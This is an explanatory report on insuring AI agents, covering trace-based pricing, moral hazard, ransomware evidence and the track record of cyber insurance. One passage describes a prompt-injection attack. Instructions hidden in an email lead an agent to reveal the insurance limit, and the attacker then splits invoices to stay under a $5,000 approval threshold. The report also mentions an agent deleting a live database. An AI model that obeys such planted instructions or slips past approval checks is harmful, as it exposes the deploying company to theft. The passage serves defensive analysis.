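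The same agent can be nearly harmless at one company and dangerous at another. Xu and colleagues therefore price each run separately, as a combination of the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of every action the agent took.

The action scores mentioned earlier start with a rating of how irreversible each action is. Reading a file rates 0, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. The method multiplies this rating by a weighted sum of other features, such as how much the action could affect and how clearly the log would link a loss to it. An action that changes nothing therefore adds no risk of its own. The score for the whole run gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, so a single deletion still matters among 50 harmless steps. Fixed formulas then combine the run's score with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

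In one worked example, a coding agent corrects how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. It takes ten actions, most of them harmless. The database update raises the estimated chance of a loss from 5.9% to 22.6%, and a harmless check afterwards lowers it to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

About $5,500 of that premium is a charge for unusually bad outcomes. Xu and colleagues add it because an insurer that charges only enough to cover its expected losses can easily run out of money in a bad period. Under such a formula, a cap that prevents only the very largest losses can earn a larger discount than its effect on average losses would suggest.

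Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one run with $29,200 at stake. Having an engineer check the update first would cost far less; Xu and colleagues put the review at $80. Their rule is to intervene whenever the expected saving in claims covers the cost. Leaving aside the deductible and limit, a review that prevented only 2% of the $6,453 expected loss would meet that test by saving $129.

The rule adds the insurer's claims to the cost of review, but the retailer pays the reviewer and the insurer saves on claims. Without a large enough discount, the retailer has no reason to follow the rule, which is also why it drops approval when the discount is 15%.

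### How far Xu and colleagues' results can be trusted

The paper's three main results rest on different mixtures of real and invented data:

| Result | Agent runs | Customers | Dollar losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Real coding runs | Assigned by the researchers | Set by rules |
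| Tail loss fell by 72% | 1,000 real coding runs | Assigned by the researchers | Set by rules |

Across 25,000 simulated runs, charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while pricing by customer, task and trace missed it by $569. But the simulation gave each run a hidden probability of failure, then generated the risk scores by adding a little noise to that probability, so the scores were bound to track the true risk closely. The result shows how much insurers would gain if traces revealed risk this clearly. Real coding traces revealed much less. As noted earlier, the score picked out the worse of two runs only about 64% of the time.

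The simulation is more useful for showing what happens when an insurer can't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones and charges them all the same price. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while companies using agents for financial work underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, and the price rose for the riskier ones who remained. Economists call this adverse selection. The dollar amounts are invented, but any insurer that ignores safeguards could face the same problem.

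The expert reviewer's acceptance of 295 labels is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the reviewer was checking labels already filled in, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch. In the audit, the reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

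The 72% cut brought tail loss, the average for the worst 5% of runs, down to $3,069. The method intervened in 18.8% of runs. A simpler rule, which stopped every deletion, database change and financial action, intervened in 25.7% of runs and left a tail loss of $5,018. This suggests that choosing runs by expected savings can use reviewers' time better than following a list of forbidden actions. However, the researchers assumed how much loss an intervention would prevent. If reviewers missed most dangerous actions, as the Claude Code testers did, the reduction would be much smaller.

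Changing only the price left the tail loss unchanged. Xu and colleagues conclude that accurate pricing moves losses from one party to another, while control prevents them. If the retailer pays an accurate premium and its agent then pays a forged invoice, the insurer bears the cost but the forger still has the money, whereas a person who stops the payment prevents the loss.

The distinction is useful, but the test overstates it because the customers don't change their safeguards when their premiums change. A real retailer might start approving payments to save $57,100. The price would then lead to control, as a discount is supposed to do, but the paper doesn't test this.

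### How long a price stays valid

Massachusetts anaesthetists moved to a lower risk class in stages over about three years. Their insurer could wait that long because monitoring a patient's oxygen was much the same job in 1990 as in 1987. AI agents change faster. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents at the end of a one-year policy can handle tasks about eight times as long as at the start. A company may then give its agent larger jobs, which could change both the likelihood and the cost of a failure before the policy is renewed.

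Some numbers in the formula go out of date faster than others. The cost of rebuilding the retailer's order database depends mainly on the database, so an old estimate of severity may still be accurate. The number of payments changes, but the insurer can count them again. The probability of a mistake depends on the model and can change as soon as the provider replaces it.

Safeguards also differ in how much their effect depends on the model. A $5,000 daily limit enforced by the payment company restricts losses whichever model the agent uses. A filter that stopped 70% of attacks on one model may stop far fewer on the next. Human approval is somewhere in between, because the staff stay the same but a better model's mistakes may be rarer and harder to catch.

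Traces could help insurers keep up, because they accumulate much faster than claims. The retailer's agent produces 100,000 payment records a year and only two large losses. But Xu and colleagues show mathematically that an insurer needs more comparable runs as it tracks more features, and far more as cost differences between customers become harder to detect. If a new model behaves differently, the old runs may no longer be comparable, and the insurer has to start collecting again. Xu and colleagues recommend that policies specify whether they cover losses under a new model version, and that a major upgrade trigger fresh underwriting or a new premium.

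Frequent repricing makes premiums more accurate but weakens the incentive to invest. Suppose a better sandbox costs the retailer $40,000 to build and earns a discount of $20,000 a year. The discount must last two years to cover the cost, so the retailer has little reason to build the sandbox if the insurer may withdraw the discount at the next model release. Insurers could guarantee discounts for several years for safeguards that work regardless of the model, such as a spending cap, and reprice the rest of the policy whenever the model changes. The discount for a filter, for example, would last only until the next test.

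## Moral hazard and risk compensation when agents are insured

Once a policy covers losses from forged invoices, the retailer has less reason to pay for human approval, because the savings go mostly to the insurer. This is moral hazard, the main reason to doubt that insurance makes agents safer.

Three other problems also raise claims and are easy to confuse with moral hazard:

- Risk compensation means taking on riskier activity because one feels protected. The retailer adds an approval step, feels safer, and lets the agent pay suppliers as well as refund customers. This can happen without any insurance.
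- Adverse selection means that the riskiest buyers want cover most. Shops whose agents already make expensive mistakes rush to buy a policy, but none of them changes how it runs its agent.
- Fraud means deceiving the insurer. A shop owner tells the agent to pay a friend's fake invoice, then claims for the payment as the agent's mistake.

Better application questions reduce adverse selection, and investigators can catch fraud. Neither does much about an honest retailer that stops reading invoices because the insurer will pay for the bad ones.

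### Care and activity

The retailer's expected losses depend on what economists call care and activity. Care is how safely it runs the agent, and activity is how much work it gives the agent and how risky that work is. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a driver's speed is a matter of care, and whether to drive at all is a matter of activity.

The expected loss per payment can fall while total expected losses rise. In the pricing example, the agent makes 100,000 payments a year with an expected loss of 80 cents each, or $80,000 in total. Human approval reduces this to 40 cents a payment, or $40,000 in total. But if this reassures the retailer enough to let the agent make 250,000 payments a year, total expected losses rise to $100,000.

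That expansion might still be worthwhile if it saves enough staff time, but it is a problem if the retailer expands only because someone else bears the losses.

Moral hazard works through the people who decide what an agent may do. The agent itself has no money at stake and doesn't become careless because its owner bought a policy. But companies can expand an agent's activity unusually quickly. A delivery firm that wants to double its driving needs more vans and drivers, while a retailer may only have to change a setting to double its agent's activity.

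### The retailer with and without insurance

An uninsured retailer pays $30,000 a year for human approval because the step prevents $40,000 of expected losses. Now suppose the retailer buys full cover at a flat premium, which is the same with or without approval. The step then saves the retailer nothing, so it drops the step.

Coinsurance restores part of the incentive. If the retailer keeps a share *k* of every loss and gets no discount, approval saves it *k* × $40,000. Approval costs $30,000, so the retailer will pay for it only if *k* is at least 75%.

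A discount lowers the share it has to keep. The premium for full cover was about $114,300, so a 15% discount was worth about $17,100. If the premium shrinks with the share of losses that the insurer covers, the discount shrinks too, and the retailer adopts approval when

*k* × $40,000 + (1 − *k*) × $17,100 ≥ $30,000

which means keeping about 56% of its losses.

| Retailer's insurance | What approval saves the retailer | Does it pay $30,000 for approval? | Expected losses afterwards |
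|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | Yes | $40,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No | $80,000 |
| Keeps 20% of losses, no discount | $8,000 | No | $80,000 |
| Keeps 20% of losses, 15% discount | $21,700 | No | $80,000 |
| Keeps 60% of losses, 15% discount | $30,900 | Yes | $40,000 |

Insurance with weak pricing can therefore be worse for safety than no insurance, and here it doubles expected losses. An insurer probably can't fix this with coinsurance alone, because few companies would want a policy that left them with 56% of every loss.

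A retailer that was careless before it bought insurance would have had no human approval step to drop. The result also depends on what the safeguard costs. A retailer that keeps 10% of its losses and gets no premium discount will pay for a safeguard only if each dollar spent prevents at least $10 of losses. A spending cap could easily prevent that much, but human approval prevents only $1.33 of losses per dollar.

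### Partial cover or observation

Moral hazard entered modern economics largely through health insurance. Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) discusses patients who use more treatment because an insurer pays for it. Insurance in that case raises the cost of dealing with an illness that has already happened. An insured retailer with a deleted database might likewise hire the most expensive recovery firm it can find.

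*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) examines the care customers take before a loss, both when the insurer can observe it and when it can't. An insurer that can't observe care has to leave the customer with part of the loss, while one that can observe it can reward care directly and safely offer fuller cover.

An insurer of AI agents can verify a spending cap much more easily than whether staff are paying attention. It could therefore offer nearly full cover for losses that a verified cap limits, and require the retailer to keep a larger share of losses that depend on human attention. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar split, with ordinary cover for database changes that a log can verify, and coinsurance and sublimits for only partly verifiable claims over a model's output. However, they are concerned with proving what the agent did, not whether staff were careful.

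Companies can still be better off with insurance even when it creates moral hazard. Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, finds that liability insurance changes people's incentives to take care but is still socially desirable because it relieves people of risk. A retailer could sensibly accept somewhat higher average losses to be protected against a $2 million loss that would close it down.

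Coinsurance can weaken an insurer's incentive to fight a lawsuit, because the insurer pays only part of the claim. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, uses this to explain why doctors typically have almost complete cover, even though theory predicts that insurers will make them share the cost of malpractice claims. Suppose $100,000 of legal work would reduce an expected award by $200,000. An insurer that bears the whole award would pay for the work, but one that bears a quarter would save only $50,000, so it wouldn't. This matters less for forged invoices and overpaid refunds, where nobody is suing the retailer, so coinsurance suits those losses better.

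### Evidence from drivers and homeowners

Nobody has yet measured whether companies run their agents less carefully after buying insurance. The best field evidence on moral hazard comes from car insurance. According to NBER's digest of the research, an insured driver might drive slightly faster, buy an old car without airbags, or drive further. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) uses data on US states from 1970 to 1998 to test whether such changes cause more deaths.

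Cohen and Dehejia estimated the effect of car insurance on traffic deaths using only the changes in cover that compulsory insurance laws produced, which many states adopted at different times during this period. Comparing states with many and few insured drivers could mislead, because dangerous roads may lead people to buy insurance. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point that share fell. The effect remained after accounting for miles driven, which suggests that newly insured drivers took less care, though they may also have driven more.

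Together, those figures imply that the laws increased deaths by nearly 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect on deaths directly, the laws appeared to raise or lower deaths depending on which years and controls they used. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully and offset some of the harm. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the 2% figure less reliable.

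*On the Road Again* finds that increases in the minimum insurance drivers had to buy were associated with higher death rates between 1982 and 2006, which also fits moral hazard. The evidence on no-fault laws, which limit drivers' right to sue each other, is more mixed. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these laws increased deaths by about 6%, while Trout cites a research review that found no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

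The best-known dispute over risk compensation is about safety equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to compulsory seat belts and other safety features by driving more dangerously, and that the resulting deaths among pedestrians and others cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later studies generally found smaller offsets. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that the laws made drivers more careless.

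Cohen therefore found a harmful response to insurance but not to seat belts, plausibly because a driver wearing a seat belt still bears the cost of any accident, while an insured driver passes on much of it. Two studies of driving aren't enough to establish how companies will behave with AI agents. If companies respond as drivers did, the retailer is more likely to become careless because it bought a policy than because it added an approval step.

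Trout cites studies finding that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because cautious, worried people do both. In an experiment by Mol, Botzen and Blasch, moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses than for more likely ones. People may not think about remote dangers enough for insurance to change their behavior.

The disaster studies don't prove that insurance leaves care unchanged, because worried homeowners might have taken even more precautions if they had been uninsured. Future studies of AI agents could have a similar problem. If cautious companies are the first to buy AI cover, insured agents will have fewer accidents than uninsured ones even if every buyer becomes a little less careful after buying it.

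### Developers and managers who rely on someone else's policy

A retailer's insurance can also make the agent's developer less careful. Suppose two developers sell refund agents that differ only in safety and price. The first agent loses a retailer $80,000 a year, while the second loses it $40,000 but costs $30,000 a year more. An uninsured retailer buys the second. A retailer with full cover at a flat premium buys the first, so the developer of the safer agent loses a sale.

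Similarly, Trout notes that garages can overcharge insured drivers, who care less about the price. An insurer can respond by charging more to cover the less safe agent, if it knows which agent that is. It might also try to recover its payment from the developer. But an insurer generally takes over only the rights its customer had, and a retailer may have signed most of them away in the developer's contract.

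The person at the retailer who buys the insurance may not be the person who sets up the agent. Suppose the finance department insures the agent for refunds, and a manager who hears that "the agent is insured" lets it pay suppliers too. The policy might not cover those payments. Feeling protected is enough to cause risk compensation, so the retailer could take on more risk and then bear the whole loss. A policy that covers the agent only for a defined job limits what the insurer pays, but it makes the agent safer only if the manager knows what that job includes.

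### Attackers and insured victims

Criminals can also respond to a victim's insurance. Trout calls this third-party moral hazard and gives kidnap insurance as an example. If kidnappers expect an insurer to pay, insured people become more attractive targets. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning such insurance reduced kidnappings. But where it is legal, insurers have worked hard to avoid encouraging the crime.

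The best evidence on attackers in computer crime comes from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to restore them. In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks reported to the Dutch police or handled by a company that helps victims respond, mostly between 2019 and 2022. Of the insured victims, 44% paid a ransom, compared with 24% of the uninsured. Among those who paid, the average payment was about €708,000 for insured victims and €133,000 for uninsured victims.

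Insured companies also differ from uninsured ones in other ways, such as their revenue and whether they have working backups. Meurs and colleagues accounted for these differences in 382 attacks and found that insured victims were no more likely to pay, but those who did paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured victims. This resembles Arrow's problem in medicine, since insurance appears to raise the cost of an event that has already happened.

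One of the first things ransomware attackers do after breaking in is search the victim's files for insurance documents, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance*, so they may find out that the victim is insured. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied ransom negotiations in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*. They found that insurance again made no clear difference to whether victims paid, but that attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts on the original demand.

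The two studies draw on the same set of Dutch cases, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Companies that depend heavily on their computers may also be more likely to buy insurance and more willing to pay higher ransoms. Still, higher ransoms and smaller discounts are what we would expect if attackers took insurance into account. Neither study shows that insured companies are attacked more often, since an attacker who finds the policy after breaking in didn't choose the victim because of it.

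For a company that uses AI agents, the practical danger is that an agent can read the insurance policy. An attacker who hides instructions in an email might get the agent to reveal the policy's limit, which is the most the insurer would pay. If the policy requires human approval for payments above $5,000, an attacker who learns this could send invoices for $4,900 to avoid review. The company can reduce this danger by keeping the policy where neither the agent nor an intruder on its network can read it.

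Meurs and colleagues suggest that insurers make victims pay a share of any ransom, or set a lower coverage limit for ransoms than for lost business. With 30% coinsurance, a €700,000 ransom would cost the victim €210,000, so the victim would have a reason to bargain or to restore its files from backups. With a lower limit for ransoms, the victim would still have coverage for lost business to help it survive a long shutdown without paying the criminals.

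### What keeps an insured company careful

Even with full cover, a retailer loses managers' time to an accident, may lose customers and could face a higher premium the next year. Human approval reduces the expected number of large losses from two a year to one, so it is worth $30,000 to a fully insured retailer if each loss causes at least $30,000 of harm that the policy doesn't cover.

Moral hazard is probably strongest for financial losses that a company can keep private. PocketOS's customers noticed at once when an agent deleted its database, and fear of losing them would give a company in its position good reason to be careful whatever its insurance. A retailer's agent can pay a forged invoice without customers finding out, so fear of losing them gives the retailer less reason to be careful.

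Deductibles also give insured companies some reason to stay careful. The retailer's large losses are $40,000 each, so with a $50,000 deductible per loss it would pay for all of them itself and keep the approval step. The insurer would pay only for worse accidents, which are what most companies need insurance for.

A deductible does less to encourage precautions against those worse accidents. Suppose a separate backup costs $2,000 a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of a $400,000 loss, saving $4,000 a year in expected losses. With the $50,000 deductible and 10% coinsurance from the earlier policy, the retailer would bear only $85,000 of that loss. The backup would save the retailer only $850 a year on average, so the retailer won't buy it.

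The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is an uninsured part of the loss, so insurers deserve little credit for the care that policyholders still take because of it. Trout replies that people don't become careless in exact proportion to their cover, and that even a small deductible can have a large effect on their behaviour.

Refusing to cover large payments that no human approved, as described earlier, also preserves the incentive to have someone approve each one, but not to read the invoice first. The insurer would need to check the records of only about two payments a year instead of 100,000.

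Premiums that rise with usage can also discourage excessive activity, as Trout argues. Suppose the retailer could give its agent another 50,000 payments a year without human approval. Each would save 60 cents of staff time and add 80 cents of expected losses. An uninsured retailer would decline. A fully insured retailer paying a fixed annual premium would accept, because it would gain $30,000 while the insurer bore the additional $40,000 in expected losses. If the insurer converted the same premium to a charge of about $1.14 per payment, the retailer would decline again.

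Charging per payment also has drawbacks. The $1.14 includes the insurer's margin, so it would also deter payments worth $1 each, which an uninsured retailer would sensibly let the agent make. The charge is also the same for an $80 refund and a $40,000 supplier payment, so the insurer would do better to charge by the amount of money the agent moves. Neither method rewards the retailer for reading invoices, because the charge is the same whether or not anyone reads them.

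## What cyber insurance did for security

An insurer that charges per payment gives a retailer a reason to use its agent less, but not to run it more carefully. Cyber insurers have had the same problem for almost 30 years. They soon learned to charge large companies more than small ones, but mostly failed to charge careful companies less than careless ones. Supporters and critics of AI insurance both cite this record because cyber insurers also started with a new technology, little claims data and safeguards that outsiders find hard to check.

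### From inspections to short questionnaires

Early cyber insurers examined their customers closely. In 1997 AIG began covering companies for up to $250,000 of legal costs and settlements after a theft of credit card data. The policy cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 if a computer security association had audited and certified the customer's website (Mauro and Grossman, 2025). (The cyber insurer Coalition funded their report, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance*, which recommends letting insurers sell security products with policies.) Another insurer, J.S. Wurzler, charged companies running Windows NT 5% to 15% more after carrying out about 400 security assessments. These prices were partly guesswork, but customers could see from them how much a particular choice would cost.

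New laws then created most of the demand. In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, and 33 states had such laws by 2007. People who learned of a breach could sue. By 2015 the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people, according to a survey cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). The US cyber insurance market grew from less than $100 million in 2002 to about $1.5 billion in 2015.

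Many people expected security to improve as the cyber insurance market grew. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in 2001 that insurers would soon set premiums based on the brand of firewall a company used. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the market grow. The department reasoned, much as advocates of AI insurance do now, that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, reward them with discounts, and update their demands every year, while a regulator might take many years to pass one rule.

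By then insurers were checking less than they had in the 1990s, and some large customers could get cover after a phone call. Claims were low and competition was strong, so an insurer that required a long assessment could lose the customer to one that didn't. In 2015 US cyber insurers paid out about 41 cents in claims for every dollar of premium, compared with about 69 cents in commercial property and casualty insurance generally.

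Ola Sage, who ran a small business, described the result to a US Senate subcommittee that year. Her company had spent the year adopting all of the government's voluntary cybersecurity framework. The renewal form asked only whether its network security had changed and, if so, whether it had suffered a breach, so she had nowhere to report the work. The company's revenue had grown, and its premium rose by 12%.

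Researchers who studied insurers' documents found that her experience was typical. Romanosky and colleagues examined 96 pricing formulas that insurers had filed with three US states between 2009 and 2016. Only 35% included security as a factor, Mauro and Grossman report, and most of those sorted customers into broad risk categories instead of using their answers to the questionnaire. A company's answers about its security could therefore have no effect on the price it paid.

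In *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (2019), Woods studied nine insurers in Britain and found that the number of questions on their application forms about an area of security was a poor guide to how much their underwriters thought it mattered. Talesh and Cunningham, whom Trout quotes, concluded in 2021 that insurers' growing use of data and technology had changed their behaviour very little and was "largely symbolic".

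### Ransomware and the return of requirements

Insurers could afford this approach while most claims came from stolen data. Ransomware made it expensive because it can shut down any company that depends on computers, even one that holds no credit card numbers. By 2020, US cyber insurers were paying out about 67 cents per dollar of premium, with individual insurers ranging from 25 cents to $1.14. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

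Higher losses also gave insurers more bargaining power. As more companies wanted cover, insurers competed less for customers and could demand more of them. Many began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Another common requirement was endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder.

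Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly on the pandemic. Staff suddenly worked from home, companies rushed to open their networks to them, and criminals took advantage. Loss ratios later returned to their earlier level, which fits this account. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the jump in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and the pandemic can't explain claims made in 2019.

The pandemic also doesn't fully excuse the insurers. A company that described its office network on a form in January 2020 might have had hundreds of people logging in from home by April, and an insurer that asked questions only once a year had no way of knowing. Insurers face the same problem with AI agents even without a pandemic, because a deployer can change what an agent is allowed to do at any time.

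### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fail too

Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, predict that AI insurers will set prices that keep themselves solvent but do little to make AI safer. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now, instead of waiting for insurers as the US government did with cybersecurity. Their argument rests on several claims about cyber insurance, some better supported than others.

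Schwarcz and Wolff first point to gaps in cyber insurers' data. US companies had to report thefts of personal information but usually not ransomware or espionage, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar gaps for AI, and add that an insurer may never learn that AI contributed to a loss. They make an exception for frequent accidents that are hard to hide, such as self-driving car crashes.

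Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss history, so the lack of one is weak evidence about how well insurers will eventually price it. That is true, but cyber losses remained hard to learn from over time. In a study by Romanosky that Woods cites, fewer than 0.3% of companies in most industries had a recorded incident each year. Woods calculates that a randomised trial of a product that halved attacks would need more than 8,600 companies to show that it worked at all. If half of them used the product, that half could expect only about six incidents and the other half about 13.

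AI agents may be easier to study, since their small errors are frequent enough to count.

Schwarcz and Wolff also claim that insurers can't tell how secure a customer is. A company may encrypt its data badly, or forget to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts, and still truthfully answer yes on the insurer's form. More accurate methods exist, but Schwarcz and Wolff say many cyber insurers avoid them for fear of upsetting clients.

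This is probably their strongest point, and the early history supports it. Insurers knew how to inspect a customer's systems in the 1990s but stopped doing it when competition made inspections costly. Better tests for AI agents won't help much if insurers stop inspecting again, and Testudo's promise of no long audits suggests that they could.

Most insurers can't assess security well, so they set premiums by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff say companies learn from this that spending on security won't lower their premiums, as Sage discovered. Insurers do have a reason to use revenue. In one study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, it was the best predictor of whether a company would make a claim. An insurer can therefore make money by looking only at revenue, without giving its customers a reason to improve their security.

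As Trout argues, even crude pricing discourages excessive activity. But this helps little when insurers base premiums on revenue, because no sensible company would turn away sales to save on cyber insurance. Charging for each payment an agent makes would suit AI agents better.

Schwarcz and Wolff also say that insurers didn't know which safeguards to demand. Even their own claim files often didn't record which safeguards a company had, partly because lawyers overseeing investigations didn't want that written down. Finally, insurers limited how much cover they sold and excluded some catastrophes, because an attack on a widely used system could hit many customers at once.

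These claims describe the market before about 2020 very well. The claim that insurers don't know which safeguards work has weakened since, because insurers and brokers have begun to publish studies comparing their customers' safeguards with the insurance claims those customers file.

### Which safeguards went with fewer claims

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that compare companies' security measures with what later happened to the companies, all using data on real systems facing real attackers. Seven studies came from academia and eleven from industry, mostly from insurance brokers and young insurers that specialise in technology. The insurance industry had therefore begun to produce the kind of evidence that the government had hoped for about a decade earlier, in 2012.

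The most useful study for an underwriter was published in 2023 by Marsh, a large insurance broker. Marsh compared customers' claims with their answers to questions about 11 safeguards. For each safeguard, it divided the probability of a claim among companies that said they lacked it by the probability among companies that said they had it. The table below shows six of the results. Its last column shows how many of every 100 companies with the safeguard would make a claim if 10 of every 100 without it did.

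| Safeguard | Marsh's ratio | Claims per 100 companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening systems | 5.58 | 1.8 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 | 3.4 |
| Endpoint monitoring | 2.23 | 4.5 |
| Security training | 1.76 | 5.7 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 6.4 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 6.9 |

Across the 18 studies, hardening was the best sign of security by a wide margin. Hardening means reducing what an attacker can exploit, for example by closing network connections that nobody needs. The next best sign was how quickly a company installed software updates. Coalition found that customers with even one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

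Multi-factor authentication came last of the 11, although it had become one of the safeguards insurers most often required. The result is surprising because multi-factor authentication protects individual accounts very well. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. In a study of Google accounts, approving logins on a phone or other device stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks and 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

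*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that companies often introduce multi-factor authentication unevenly. A hypothetical company with 200 accounts, each with a 0.5% chance of compromise a year, would expect one compromise a year. If multi-factor authentication removed 99% of the risk from each account it covered, the company would expect 0.01 compromises a year with every account covered, but about 0.06, or six times as many, with 10 old accounts left out.

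That would still be a 94% reduction, so gaps like these explain Marsh's weak result only if attackers look for them. Marsh's customers may also be large companies that attract more capable attackers.

Another likely reason is that Microsoft and Marsh measured different things. Microsoft counted compromised accounts, while Marsh counted insurance claims, many of which don't begin with a stolen password. If only a third of claims did, even perfect authentication would prevent only that third and give a ratio of 1.5, close to Marsh's 1.44. A safeguard can work very well against one kind of attack but reduce an insurer's costs only modestly. Requiring human approval for large payments could have a similarly limited effect, because it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database.

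The review's main conclusion is that how a company implements a safeguard seems to matter more than whether it has one. Its evidence on software updates supports this, since those studies measured how quickly companies acted. The hardening result is weaker support, because Marsh only asked companies whether they used "hardening techniques", so the best predictor in its study was the answer to a yes-or-no question. Companies that could truthfully say yes probably had capable technical staff, who would have prevented many claims in other ways too.

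Another result in the review could easily cause similar confusion. Among ransomware victims, 69% of companies with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the companies that had it were probably better run in general and had better ways to recover.

Few of the 18 studies were designed to show cause and effect. Marsh looked at each safeguard separately, without accounting for the others, so its ratio of 5.58 for hardening doesn't mean that claims would fall by 82% if an insurer made every customer harden its systems. Researchers also study what they can measure, so settings visible from the internet get more attention than a company's internal controls. Still, hardening and fast updates did well in several kinds of study, and there are good technical reasons to expect them to work.

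### What the defenders of cyber insurance can show

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Trout's main evidence is that insurers now agree on minimum safeguards, scan customers' systems continuously and make a steady profit. Each of these could be true even if insurance had not made any company safer.

The agreement on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection shows that competing insurers can settle on common requirements. Trout takes it as proof that insurers can find safeguards that stay useful as technology changes, but Marsh's figures suggest that one of the two makes a fairly small difference to claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that government rules requiring specific safeguards are unlikely to reduce risk, and the same reasoning applies to insurers' requirements. Companies that chose to adopt a safeguard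 may also have implemented it more carefully than companies that adopted it to qualify for insurance.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge by requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier. That would probably have helped somewhat, but Marsh's results suggest that requiring companies to harden their systems and install updates quickly might have helped more. Insurers would have found those measures harder to check with a questionnaire.

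Continuous scanning is more promising because it finds specific problems that an insurer can report to the customer the same day and the customer can fix. Coalition found that companies with exposed devices from Fortinet, a security supplier, were about three times as likely to make a claim. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of customers running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers made claims, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's email service.

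CSIS is more pessimistic, and says the cyber insurance market matured over about 20 years without developing a way to verify customers' safeguards. That seems too harsh for safeguards that can be checked from the internet, but fair for those inside a company, which external scans can't detect.

Even when scanning lowers an insurer's claims, it may not have made anyone safer. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of which 100 expose a risky device. Those 100 have a 6% chance of a claim each year and the others 2%, so the insurer expects 24 claims, a rate of 2.4%. It could respond in two ways:

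- If it refuses to renew the 100 risky customers, it expects 18 claims from the remaining 900. The rate falls to 2%, but the 100 companies are as exposed as before.
- If it persuades all 100 to remove the device, and the device was the cause of their extra risk, it expects 20 claims from 1,000 customers. The rate again falls to 2%, and this time four incidents a year don't happen.

The insurer's claims rate looks the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know what happened to the companies the insurer turned away. An insurer with enough customers could also offer free help fixing exposed devices to a random half of the customers who have them, then compare the two groups' claims.

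Loss ratios are weaker evidence still. Trout notes that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Early reports also suggest premiums didn't rise much after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused worldwide outages in 2024. Trout concludes that insurers price cyber risk well overall. But Trout says a ratio below 40% suggests the insurer is charging too much, so the 2017 figure may reflect high prices more than accurate ones.

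An insurer can also improve its loss ratio by raising prices. If it collects $10 million in premiums and pays $6.7 million in claims, its loss ratio is 67%. If it doubles its prices and keeps the same customers, the ratio falls to about 34% even if the number of attacks doesn't change. Cyber insurers raised prices steeply after 2020, so the recovery in their loss ratios doesn't show that their new requirements prevented attacks. Trout acknowledges that good overall pricing is weak evidence that insurers price individual companies well, and that exclusions and sublimits also protect their profits.

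### How much of the risk cyber insurers carry

Insurers' influence on security also depends on how many companies they cover and how much of each loss they pay. Mauro and Grossman cite estimates that about 80% of large corporations have cyber insurance, but only about 10% of small and medium-sized ones do. Trout and colleagues report that insurers worldwide collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums and pass about half of that to reinsurers. An insured company's policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

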